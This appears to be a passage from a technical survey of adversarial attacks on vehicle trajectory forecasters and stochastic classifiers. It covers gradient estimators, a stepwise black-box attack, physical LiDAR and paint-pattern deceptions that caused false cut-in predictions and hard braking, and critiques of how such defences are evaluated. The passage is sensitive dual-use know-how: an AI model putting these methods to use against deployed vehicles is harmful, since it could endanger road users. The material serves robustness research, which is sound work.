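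The high sampling rate contributes to these absurd numbers. Moving a single position by d changes the acceleration at that point by 2d/Δt². At ten positions per second, a 10-centimetre shift changes it by 20 m/s². At two positions per second, the rate in nuScenes, the same shift changes it by only 0.8 m/s². Position attacks on nuScenes are therefore much closer to real driving, although they can still change the correct answer, as the 13-metre example shows.

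An attack can also cause an error of 4 metres without exploiting a learned weakness. Moving only the last position by 0.77 metres shifts the straight-line forecaster's prediction by an average of 5.8 metres over the 1.2 seconds.

The position attack added 3.9 metres of error, while the control attack with a free future added only 0.9 metres, even though it moved the car further. Most of the position attack's effect therefore came from jagged histories that no car could produce, not from the size of the shift.

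The drop from 1.030 to 0.250 metres is harder to interpret because the constraint on the future also shrank the perturbation, from 0.84 to 0.15 metres. The added error per metre of perturbation changed little, from 1.1 to 0.9, so a weaker attack would account for most of the drop, even if the model made just as many mistaken responses.

Even the 0.250 metres is not clearly the model's fault. Schumann and colleagues still measure ADE from the recorded future, although the altered car may follow a path up to 0.9 metres to the side. A forecaster that predicted the altered path perfectly could therefore show an ADE increase of 0.135 metres. Measuring from the altered future would remove this ambiguity but would not establish how probable that future was, because the constraint ensures only that the original manoeuvre remains possible, not that it remains as likely.

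### Collisions that the forecast misses

In the false negative collision attack, the attacker's future changes and the forecast should change with it, but doesn't. The attack minimises the sum of two distances: the smallest gap between the attacker's altered path and the self-driving car, and the gap between the forecasts from the altered and the original history. More than 70 percent of the altered paths ended in a collision, whether Schumann and colleagues perturbed controls or positions. The forecast came at most 1.2 seconds before impact, when the self-driving car could only just have stopped.

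ADE misses this attack because it compares the forecast with the recorded future. Comparing the forecast with the path the attacker actually took would reveal the error.

It is debatable whether this is a fault in the model. When the attack perturbed the controls, the history shifted by only a few centimetres, so a robust model should give almost the same forecast as before. A driver could also behave normally until the forecast is made and only then decide to crash. These runs did not require the future path to stay near the recorded one, and comparing them with runs that altered only the future would show how much the perturbed history contributes. The model would be at fault if it gave the collision course too little probability for an approach of that kind, but this is hard to determine from data on drivers who rarely crash.

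### What the published figures can support

Figures from unconstrained position attacks overstate what a hostile driver could do, and a simple filter on acceleration would catch many of the altered histories. These figures can also make comparisons between defences misleading, because smoothing the history would remove much of the position attack's effect on the simulator data but might do little against a path that a car can drive. *DTP-Attack* (2026), the black-box method, raised errors by factors of 1.9 to 4.2 with shifts below 0.45 metres. Interpreting such factors also requires the accelerations involved and some check that the recorded future is still reachable.

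Realistic attacks can still be strong. In later work on smoothing, Schumann and colleagues used the constrained attack on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. With perturbations limited to 0.25 metres, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. It's hard to see such a large increase as a correct response when the car can still follow its original path. The ADE of ADAPT, another forecaster, rose only from 0.537 to 0.747 metres, even with a limit of 1 metre. Evidently, the choice of model and dataset can matter more than the size of the perturbation.

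Other results on the same roundabouts need more caution. Using *STEP*, a benchmarking platform, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked several forecasters that output six trajectories, and scored only the trajectory nearest the true one. The ADE of AutoBot rose from 1.65 to about 14.5 metres, and that of Wayformer from 1.36 to about 10.2. But these errors were almost the same whether the limit was 0.25 or 1 metre, and whether the attack had targeted the same model or a different one. The researchers interpret this as evidence that attacks transfer easily between models. However, the errors may instead come from something common to all the altered histories. For example, the attack procedure smooths every trajectory, and the researchers suggest this is why ADAPT sometimes improved under attacks on other models. Testing the forecasters on histories that were smoothed but not attacked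 would distinguish the two explanations.

### When the false history comes from the sensors

All of this assumes that the car really drove the altered history. If the history was altered by a tracking error or an attack on the sensor data, the car still drove the original history X, so the recorded future Y is the right reference, even when no car could have driven the false history.

The ideal forecast then has to allow for errors in the observed history O:

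p(Y|O) = ∫ p(Y|X) p(X|O) dX

The term p(X|O) is the probability of each true history X given the history O that the tracker reported. If O contains an acceleration of 53 m/s², the true history is almost certainly a smoother one nearby, and the forecast should hardly change. On this view, the position attack has exposed a fault in a forecaster whose prediction jumps by 4 metres. How often real tracking errors are this damaging is a separate question.

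In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) produced errors of this kind on a real car. They placed two A3-sized pieces of cardboard near a parked Tesla, at positions computed to distort what a passing car's laser scanner (LiDAR) detected. Trajectron++ then predicted that the parked car would move into the passing car's path. The planned path changed by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials at 5 or 10 km/h. Random placements never succeeded in their tests.

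These attacks typically moved a vehicle's detected position by up to 1 metre and sometimes reversed its heading between frames, a change no car can make. A check based on the bicycle model still flagged only 178 of 400 attacked scenes. Lou and colleagues concentrated on the latest frame, where a perturbation has the most effect. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) extends the method to consecutive frames.

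False histories can also look like ordinary driving. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for a vehicle's bodywork that misleads camera-based detectors differently from each angle. In tests on nuScenes recordings with the pattern rendered onto the vehicles, the detected position drifted by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames, as if the car were starting to cut in. The forecasts moved by about 3 metres, and the self-driving car braked hard in 55 percent of cases with Trajectron++ and 62 percent with another forecaster. The forecast was wrong and the braking unnecessary, but predicting a cut-in may have been reasonable, since a car that really was cutting in could produce the same three positions. A more robust forecaster might therefore not help.

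## How is an attack gradient computed through random sampling?

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, but a forecaster that samples has no single loss. Two runs on the same history give two trajectories, two errors and two gradients. The attacker therefore tries to raise the expected loss,

J(δ) = E[ℓ(Ŷ)], where Ŷ is a draw from p(Y|X + δ)

and ℓ is the score of one sampled future, for instance its ADE. Averaging ℓ over many samples gives a good estimate of J, but differentiating it is harder. The perturbation changes the distribution that the samples come from, and a stored list of sampled trajectories holds no record of how each would have moved under a slightly different δ.

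### Two estimators

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, moves the gradient inside the integral that defines the expectation:

∇J = ∫ ℓ(y) ∇p(y|X + δ) dy = ∫ ℓ(y) p(y|X + δ) ∇log p(y|X + δ) dy

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. The result is again an expectation under p, so L samples are enough to estimate it:

∇J ≈ (1/L) Σⱼ ℓ(yⱼ) ∇log p(yⱼ|X + δ)

Each term is the direction that makes one sampled future more probable, weighted by that future's loss. The method doesn't differentiate ℓ, so ℓ can be a yes-or-no quantity such as whether two cars touch. But it needs the density of each sample. A CVAE can compute this density for the latent draw Z but not for a trajectory, so an attacker can apply the formula to Z and add the ordinary gradient through the decoder.

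The reparameterisation estimator rewrites each sample as y = g(X + δ, η), where the distribution of the noise η doesn't depend on δ. The gradient can then pass straight through the average:

∇J ≈ (1/L) Σⱼ ∇ℓ(g(X + δ, ηⱼ))

For a CVAE, we write the latent variable as Z = μ(X + δ) + σ(X + δ)·η, where η is standard normal, and run ordinary backpropagation through μ, σ and the decoder. A conditional GAN needs no such rewriting, because its noise has the same distribution for every history. Both ℓ and g must be differentiable.

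Suppose the forecast is a single number y = m + η, with η standard normal, and the attacker wants to raise E[y²] by changing m. Since E[y²] = m² + 1, the true gradient is 2m, or 20 at m = 10. Reparameterisation gives 2(m + η) from one draw, which has mean 20 and variance 4. The score function gives y²(y − m) = (m + η)²η. Its mean is also 20, but its second moment is m⁴ + 18m² + 15. Subtracting (2m)² leaves a variance of m⁴ + 14m² + 15, or 11,415. The attacker would need to average about 2,850 score-function draws to match the precision of one reparameterised draw.

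PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so the attack depends on how often the estimated sign is wrong. Subtracting a constant from the loss is a standard way to reduce the variance of the score-function gradient estimate. This leaves the estimate's mean unchanged because ∇log p averages to zero.

| Estimator, at m = 10 | Variance of one draw | Wrong sign, one draw | Wrong sign, mean of 50 draws |
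|---|---|---|---|
| Reparameterisation | 4 | almost never | almost never |
| Score function | 11,415 | 50% | about 9% |
| Score function, with 101 subtracted from y² | 810 | 2% | almost never |

The subtraction nearly solves the problem here only because there is a single noise variable. In a forecast with many noise variables, each coordinate of the score-function gradient also includes the variation in the loss caused by all the others.

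### Tests on share prices and electricity use

Yoon and colleagues built on the time-series attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020). The forecaster in that paper is a recurrent network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next value, draws that value, and feeds it back in to predict the one after. After a few steps the joint distribution has no closed form, but it is simple to reparameterise. Each value is yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + σ(hᵢ)ηᵢ, where hᵢ is the network's internal state and ηᵢ is a standard normal draw, so the whole future is a differentiable function of the history and the draws.

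The attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · φ(E[χ(Ŷ)], t)

where φ measures the distance between the expected statistic and its false target. Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations at each of many values of c, and kept the best result that stayed within the limit on ‖δ‖. Each gradient estimate used 50 samples. Judging the outcome took far more, about 10,000, because share returns are so noisy.

The first test used a model trained on 1990s share prices of companies in the S&P 500 index. The model took 241 daily prices and predicted the next ten. A decision rule then classed each share as "buy", "sell" or "uncertain" from its expected return, and the attack tried to force a chosen class. The perturbation δ was measured relative to the prices, so a norm of 0.1 means changing one price by 10 percent or a hundred prices by 1 percent each. At that norm, the attack succeeded in 16 percent more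 cases with reparameterisation than with the score function. Another attack targeted a strategy that buys the ten shares with the best forecasts and sells the ten with the worst. A norm of 0.016 was enough to turn the strategy's profit into a loss.

The second test used the hourly electricity consumption of 370 households. An existing model predicted the next day's consumption from one week of data, and the attack tried to raise or lower the forecast for the eighteenth hour by 50 percent. At a norm of 1.0, reparameterisation produced an underestimate of at least 20 percent for 70 percent of the sequences. The score function again did worse. Overestimates were harder to cause. At a norm of 0.8, the median error was about 15 percent for upward attacks and 20 percent for downward ones. The researchers attributed this difference to the dataset.

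The 16 percent margin is small compared with the variance ratio in the worked example, probably because a thousand small steps average out much of the noise. A noisy estimator would probably weaken an attack inside a training loop more, since that attack has only a few steps.

Later work on time series settled on reparameterisation. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, used it to degrade the forecast of one series by altering only other series, much as an odd history for one car can degrade the forecast for its neighbour. They ran PGD on all the other series, then kept only the changes to the few series it had altered most.

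The ADE attacks that Schumann and colleagues run on vehicle forecasters also average over sampled futures. In their work on smoothing, the attack with a 1-metre limit raised ADE on the left-turn simulator data from 0.473 to 2.057 metres for Trajectron++ and from 1.169 to 2.952 metres for ADAPT. Sampling evidently doesn't stop a gradient attack, but it may weaken one.

### Mixtures and discrete latent variables

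Reparameterisation needs a sample that moves smoothly when δ changes, and a choice between modes doesn't. Take the junction example, with an error of 1 metre for "straight" and 10 metres for "right turn". If p(δ) is the probability of "straight", the expected error is

J(δ) = p(δ) + 10(1 − p(δ)) = 10 − 9p(δ)

so the true gradient is −9∇p. A program samples the mode by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and choosing "straight" if u < p(δ). With u held fixed, a tiny change in δ almost never changes the choice, so the derivative of the sampled error is zero. Backpropagation raises no warning. It returns a gradient that bends the trajectory within the sampled mode and leaves out the effect of δ on the mode probabilities, so an attacker relying on it could miss the most damaging change.

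Dang-Nhu and colleagues excluded mixtures from their method for a related reason. A Gaussian sample can be written as the mean plus a scaled standard normal draw, but a sample from a mixture of Gaussians can't, and the function that would turn a uniform draw into a mixture sample has no simple closed form.

When there are few modes, the attacker can avoid sampling them. Trajectron++ has 25 latent values, so the expectation over them is a finite sum, and the product rule gives both effects:

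∇J = Σ_z [ ℓ_z ∇p(z|X + δ) + p(z|X + δ) ∇ℓ_z ]

Here ℓ_z is the expected loss when the latent value is z. Each step takes 25 decoder passes. The gradient is even easier to compute for most leading forecasters of 2026, because they output all their trajectories and probabilities in one pass and the attacker can differentiate the weighted sum directly. It is much harder to compute for forecasters that generate motion as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model generates words. With 1,000 possible tokens and 12 steps, there are 10³⁶ sequences, too many to sum exactly. The score function still works for these forecasters, but its gradient estimates still have high variance.

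Another option is to replace the hard choice by a soft one while computing the gradient. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attack planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths for the self-driving car and pick the best. The pick has no useful gradient, so the attack differentiates a weighted average instead:

τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(β sᵥ) τᵥ

where sᵥ is the score of candidate path τᵥ and β sets how sharply the weights favour the top score. A small β gives a smooth gradient, but of an average path that the planner would never choose, like the diagonal across the corner. A large β brings the average close to the real choice, and then the gradient nearly vanishes unless two scores are almost tied. At test time the planner still makes its usual hard choice, so the reported damage is real even if the gradient was approximate.

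### The nearest of K samples

Benchmarks score the best of K samples, so it seems natural to attack that score. Cao and colleagues call this the naive attack:

max over δ in S of minₖ ‖ŷ(X + δ, Z⁽ᵏ⁾) − Y‖²

Here ŷ(X + δ, Z) is the trajectory the decoder outputs for the latent value Z. The minimum passes a gradient through only the sample nearest to the true trajectory, and which sample is nearest can change when new samples are drawn.

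Suppose the forecast is ŷ = δ + z, with z standard normal, and the true position is 0. Increasing δ from 0.5 moves the whole forecast away from the truth, so an attacker at 0.5 should keep increasing it. But among 20 samples, the one nearest the truth usually lies within a few hundredths of 0, almost as often below it as above. When it lies below, following the gradient of its error decreases δ. The nearest sample therefore gives the right direction only about 52 percent of the time, compared with nearly 99 percent for the squared error averaged over all 20 samples.

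Drawing more samples makes this worse, because the nearest sample lies closer to the ground truth. The attacker can still report best-of-K error at the end, but a smoother loss guides the search better.

### Averaging and fixed draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient from one random draw by an average over M draws at every attack step:

g = (1/M) Σₘ ∇ℓ(δ; ηₘ)

The method comes from attacks on image recognition, where the camera's viewpoint is random and one printed pattern has to work from many angles. In a forecaster, the latent noise is the random quantity, and the method is the same as the reparameterisation estimator with M draws per step. The error of the averaged gradient falls as 1/√M and the computation grows in proportion to M, so halving the error takes four times the computation.

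The random quantity can also be the time of the attack. One altered trajectory must mislead several forecasts in a row to make a planner go wrong repeatedly, so Cao and colleagues use EOT and add up the attack losses over consecutive frames. With changes limited to 1 metre, the attack caused ten collisions for a planner that relied on a normally trained AgentFormer.

An attacker can average gradients across steps instead of within each one. For an adversarial patch on another vehicle, Bouzidi and colleagues draw one random rotation, shift and scale per step and use the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of past gradients. Standard PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient component. If nine draws in ten push a coordinate up slightly and the tenth pushes it down very hard, the average gradient may point down, while PGD with one draw per step mostly steps up. An attacker who uses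 PGD should therefore average the gradients over several draws before taking the sign.

Drawing η₁, …, η_M once and reusing them at every step takes less computation than drawing new samples each time. It also makes the estimated loss a deterministic function of δ, so sampling noise no longer pushes successive steps in conflicting directions. However, δ may overfit those draws. In the toy forecast ŷ = δ + z, suppose the attacker fixes the single draw z = −1 and may choose δ between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker picks δ = −0.5 and records a squared error of 2.25, but the average on fresh draws is only 1 + δ² = 1.25. An attack optimised on fixed draws must therefore be evaluated on new ones.

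### Replacing the latent draw by its mean

Cao and colleagues remove the sampling altogether. Their deterministic-path attack decodes one trajectory, using the mean of the latent Gaussian in place of a draw:

δ = argmax over δ in S of ‖ŷ(X + δ, Ẑ) − Y‖², with Ẑ = μ(X + δ)

The gradient flows back to the history both directly through the decoder and through the network that computes μ. It is deterministic, and each step requires one forward and one backward pass. For a conditional GAN, the corresponding choice is z = 0, the mean of its noise.

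On nuScenes, the attack converged within 20 PGD steps. On undefended AgentFormer, it raised the ADE of the best of five samples from 1.86 metres to 5.09 with a 0.5-metre budget and to 8.57 with a 1-metre budget. For Social GAN, the error rose from 4.80 metres to 10.52 and 20.15 at the same budgets. The older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration, raised AgentFormer's error to only 3.34 metres at the 1-metre budget. Part of that gap probably arises because the deterministic-path attack allows jagged histories that no car could drive.

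Cao and colleagues compare the attack with two others that also avoid sampling but target only part of the model. The latent attack tries to change the distribution of Z that the model infers:

max over δ of KL( q(Z|Y, X) ‖ q(Z|Y, X + δ) )

The context attack tries to change the encoded history f(X):

max over δ of ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

The latent and context attacks were both weaker than the deterministic-path attack on a normally trained model. Cao and colleagues explain that each exploits one component, and that neither targets the forecast error, since an internal variable has no true value. A large internal change may also be harmless. If Z has a standard deviation of 0.05 and its mean shifts by 0.1, the KL divergence is 2, yet the decoder may turn both values into nearly the same path. The latent attack may also disturb a network that isn't running on the road, because the forecaster uses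 q only in training. When Cao and colleagues used each attack for adversarial training, the gaps were fairly small. At 1 metre, the attacked ADE was 4.35 metres with the deterministic path, 4.71 with the latent attack and 4.78 with the context attack.

An attack that computes its gradient along the mean path can miss a weakness in the forecaster's spread. Suppose the forecast error is δz, with z standard normal, so the perturbation δ changes only the spread. The loss is (δz)², and its expected value, δ², grows as δ moves away from zero. At the mean, z = 0, the loss and its gradient are zero for every δ, so a mean-path attack would make this forecaster look impossible to attack. Reparameterisation avoids this problem because each draw of z gives a gradient of 2δz², which always has the right sign for increasing the expected loss once δ isn't zero.

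More generally, if the forecast is ŷ = a(δ) + b(δ)z, then

E[(ŷ − y)²] = (a(δ) − y)² + b(δ)²

The gradient through the mean path includes only the first term. When an attack mainly shifts the forecast, the first term dominates, so leaving out the second changes the gradient little. This may be why the shortcut works so well on AgentFormer. An attacker who wants to widen the forecast or move probability between modes needs a different gradient.

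A real decoder isn't linear, and the mean of Z can be an unusual input for it. In a latent space with 32 independent dimensions, a typical draw lies between five and six standard deviations from the mean, so the path decoded from the mean may not resemble any of the sampled paths. A sensible check would be to start from the deterministic-path result, run more steps with an averaged gradient, and see whether the error rises further.

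### Long denoising chains

In principle, the reparameterisation estimator suits a diffusion forecaster well, because the starting noise and the noise added at each step don't depend on the history. Once the attacker fixes all this noise, the trajectory is a differentiable function of X + δ.

A long chain of denoising steps makes the gradient difficult to compute. Backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every step, so 100 steps take about 100 times the memory of one. A program can store fewer results and recompute the rest, but this takes more computation. The gradient is also a product of one factor per step. If each step stretches a small change by 5 percent, 100 steps multiply it by about 130. If each step shrinks it by 5 percent, less than 1 percent remains. Different noise sequences can also end in different modes, so gradients from separate runs may point in different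 directions even when each one is exact.

No attack designed for a diffusion-based or token-based motion forecaster appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest work targets robots and planners, and perturbs camera images instead of histories. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot controllers that generate movements by flow matching. It compares the model's velocity field, which determines each denoising step, with and without an adversarial patch, and maximises the difference at selected steps. The gradient runs through the whole rollout, so it accounts for how an early disturbance affects later steps. The choice of steps matters because gradients from different steps can conflict when added together.

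Computing the gradient takes less work if the attack doesn't backpropagate through the whole denoising chain. DP-Attacker, an earlier method from robotics, picks random denoising steps and maximises the error in the network's noise estimate at those steps. Bouzidi and colleagues tested it on DiffusionDrive, a driving planner that needs only two denoising steps before it scores its candidate paths. Every attack changed the front camera's pixels by at most 8/255 over 20 PGD steps. DP-Attacker cut the benchmark's driving score by 34 percent and raised the collision rate from 1 to 21 percent. Their own attack, DERAIL, which pushes the final path towards fast forward motion, sideways drift and abrupt braking, cut the score by 60 percent and raised the collision rate to 38 percent. An attack on the image encoder's features, similar to the context attack, had almost no effect.

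To find out why, they compared each attack's gradient with that of a separate collision loss. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two driving logs, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. DP-Attacker's noise-estimate gradient was easy to compute but almost unrelated to collisions. DERAIL had some built-in advantage because its terms were chosen to match the benchmark's safety scores. Even so, the result suggests that an attack that disturbs only a diffusion forecaster's internal steps is a poor test of its robustness.

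### Attacks that need no gradient

All of these methods assume access to the model's parameters. Yan and Yin point out that much of the research on forecasters still makes this assumption, although most deployed driving systems are closed to outsiders. *DTP-Attack* relies on yes-or-no answers instead, for instance on whether the ADE exceeds 7.5 metres, and works backwards from a successful attack:

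1. Sample altered histories at random until one meets the criterion.
2. Move it towards the original history, stopping just before the answer turns to no.
3. Take a random step sideways, at roughly the same distance from the original, and keep it if the answer is still yes.
4. Step towards the original again, with a smaller step if the answer is no.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forward step is negligible or the budget of 1,000 queries runs out.

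In one case on Apolloscape, a Chinese driving dataset, the difference from the original history fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and to 0.29 metres after 2,007.

The tests covered Trajectron++ and Grip++, a graph-network forecaster, with 100 scenes per dataset. One goal was to shift the forecast by 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthways while keeping the history drivable under a vehicle model. The attack succeeded in 76 to 81 percent of cases against the models without a map, but in only 41 percent against Trajectron++ with a map. The other goal was to make the forecast error large. For Trajectron++ without a map, the average displacement error (ADE) rose from 3.84 to 8.15 metres on nuScenes and from 1.00 to 4.23 metres on Apolloscape, where the share of missed predictions rose from 3 to 55 percent.

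The algorithm looks for the smallest change that pushes the error past a threshold, which the researchers set at 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 metres on Apolloscape. A successful attack therefore ends with an error just past the chosen threshold. The size of the change is more informative about the models, and it averaged only 0.12 metres for Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes. With a map, the attacked ADE of Trajectron++ averaged only 4.05 metres, so the attack can't have reached the 7.5-metre threshold in every scene.

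*DTP-Attack* also beat particle swarm optimisation and another black-box method. But the researchers ran their own attack first and then limited the other two to the range of perturbations it had found, which may have favoured their attack.

Sampling is a problem here too, and *DTP-Attack* avoids it by judging Trajectron++ on its most probable mode, which gives the same result every time. If the criterion depended on a random sample, a history near the boundary might satisfy it in 30 percent of queries. An algorithm that tried ten such histories and kept the first success would accept one 97 percent of the time, even though each usually fails. The attacker could query each history 20 times and take the majority result, but 1,000 queries would then yield only 50 decisions.

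## Does a forecaster's own randomness protect it?

Sampling makes the attacker's gradient noisy, so a forecaster that samples may survive an attack that would defeat a deterministic one. The attack may have failed only because it used too few draws, in which case an attacker who used more would succeed. Or the randomness may prevent anyone who can't predict the draws from finding the most damaging direction. Most research on this question concerns image classifiers.

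### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences that obfuscate gradients, meaning that they leave the attacker without a useful one. They distinguish three causes. The defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Or it may run through so many stages that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Forecasters can have all three problems even when nobody intended a defence, because the choice between modes has no useful derivative, latent draws are random, and diffusion models have long denoising chains.

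Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences presented at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random neurons on each run. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell to zero. Their attack could change each pixel value by about 3 percent of its range.

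Another defence randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8 percent, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and cut accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. By comparison, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no randomness kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same pixel limit.

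### The angle between attack and prediction

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) argues that averaging can't remove all of the protective effect of randomness. The paper studies classifiers with random weights, neurons or inputs, which average their output over several draws. The attacker computes the perturbation δ using one set of draws, and the classifier then classifies X + δ using another. Each set has its own decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, so a perturbation computed to cross one boundary has to cross a different one to succeed.

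Let m be the lead of the correct label's score over a wrong label's score, measured on the prediction draws. Let g be the gradient that points in the direction in which this lead shrinks fastest, and α the angle between g and δ. If the scores are linear in the input, the prediction survives exactly when every wrong label satisfies

‖δ‖ < m / (‖g‖ cos α)

If α is 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in that direction can succeed, however long it is. With m = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, a perfectly aimed perturbation must be longer than 0.5 to succeed, and one that is 60 degrees off must be longer than 1. Against a deterministic classifier, the attacker can compute g and aim perfectly.

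Real networks aren't linear, so for networks whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, Däubener and Fischer add (L/2)‖δ‖ to the denominator. The resulting condition guarantees survival, but in their tests it was very loose and covered almost no images at larger perturbations. The linear condition predicted the measured accuracy well for small perturbations.

### More draws for the attacker or the model

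If the gradient from one draw has mean μ and covariance Σ, the average over n draws has mean μ and covariance Σ/n, so an attacker who uses more draws gets a direction closer to μ. But the gradient g on the draws used for prediction still scatters around μ, so the angle between g and the attacker's direction doesn't shrink to zero.

The following approximate figures are for an input with many coordinates, where μ has length 1 and the variances of one draw sum to 4 across coordinates. The last column is the damage per unit of perturbation, which equals the length of g multiplied by the cosine.

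| Attack draws | Prediction draws | Angle | Length of g | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78° | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 64° | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 63° | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 64° | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 16° | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The damage more than doubles when the attack is computed from more random draws, but it doesn't change when the prediction uses more draws. With more prediction draws, the angle gets smaller and the gradient gets shorter, and these two effects cancel out. Däubener and Fischer prove that they cancel for the expected value and conclude that a designer can choose the number of prediction draws based only on accuracy and speed.

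The table also shows that the remaining protection is limited. With unlimited draws, the attacker does 1.00 of damage, the same as against a deterministic classifier with gradient μ. An attacker who knew the single prediction draw in advance could do 2.24. In this linear analysis, randomness keeps the attacker from exploiting the extra weakness of each individual draw, but it doesn't make the averaged classifier harder to fool.

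Däubener and Fischer tested pairs of similar networks in which one network had more randomness than the other. The first four networks in the table classified small pictures of clothing, and the last two classified CIFAR-10 images. The attack took one gradient step, averaged over 100 draws.

| Network | Clean accuracy with 1 and 100 prediction draws | Attacked accuracy with 1 and 100 prediction draws |
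|---|---|---|
| Random weights, less varied | 83.0%, 85.2% | 35.8%, 36.5% |
| Random weights, more varied | 79.2%, 85.7% | 44.7%, 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0%, 88.6% | 36.2%, 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8%, 88.3% | 40.6%, 39.7% |
| Dropout, 30% of neurons | 92.1%, 92.7% | 42.6%, 42.8% |
| Dropout, 60% of neurons | 92.7%, 93.7% | 47.2%, 47.0% |

As predicted, the number of prediction draws hardly mattered under attack. The only visible gain was for the network with more varied weights, and its clean accuracy rose by more. Raising the number of attack draws from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy and raised the cosine, though the cosine stayed below 1. More attack draws also helped a 100-step PGD attack.

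In every pair, the more random network held up better, by up to 11.5 percentage points. Randomness may not explain the whole difference, since training with more input noise also makes a network smoother. A one-step attack is also a weak test, and a similarly weak test had made stochastic activation pruning look robust. The experiments support the explanation based on the angle, but they provide little evidence of how accurate a network would remain against a determined attacker.

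### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification, a family of defences for image classifiers, has had much tougher tests. It adds Gaussian noise to a possibly attacked picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Like a diffusion forecaster, DiffPure combines random draws with a long chain of steps. Early evaluations approximated the gradient to save memory.

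DiffPure's designers computed gradients with the adjoint method, whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead backpropagated through a similar chain with fewer denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of steps and draws. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the running time. The figures below are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value.

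| Evaluation | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Backpropagation through a shorter chain | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 1 draw per step | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 draws per step | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 48.9% |
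| Du and colleagues | Exact gradient, 100 steps, 20 draws per step | 42.8% |

The studies used different samples of pictures, so comparisons within one study are the most reliable. These comparisons all suggest that much of the reported robustness came from testing with weak attacks.

Other purifiers fared worse. Researchers had often tested them with a shortcut that runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this fails for diffusion purifiers because, unlike simple filters such as JPEG compression, they alter a clean picture considerably. When Lee and Kim used a better gradient, the accuracy of a purifier called GDMP fell from 75.6 to 24.1 percent. Du and colleagues did the same for a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards more typical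 pictures, and its accuracy fell from 49.8 to 6.1 percent.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining robustness depends on hiding the draws. A smaller version of DiffPure kept 47.3 percent accuracy against an ordinary white-box attack. Accuracy was 45.4 percent when the attacker knew the noise added to the picture, 35.3 percent with the noise used in denoising, and 16.8 percent with both, so about 30 points depended on the attacker not knowing the draws. The attack direction averaged over many draws also differed from the most damaging direction for any one draw, which agrees with Däubener and Fischer.

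Averaging gradients across purifications can weaken an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that these gradients can conflict, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. They also object to judging each attacked picture on a single purification, because a real attacker could resubmit it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the same objection and report that diffusion purification collapses once the evaluation allows for resubmission. *TARO* (2026) reports zero accuracy for a DiffPure variant under an attack from *DiffBreak*. That attack makes smooth, large-scale changes that exceed the usual per-pixel limit, so the result isn't comparable with the 42.8 percent.

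Mishandling randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The earlier attack DiffAttack reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9 percent. When Du and colleagues ran it and tested each finished picture on 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.6 percent. They warn against stopping at the first random run in which the attack succeeds, since it may fail on most other runs with the same picture.

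### From classifiers to forecasters

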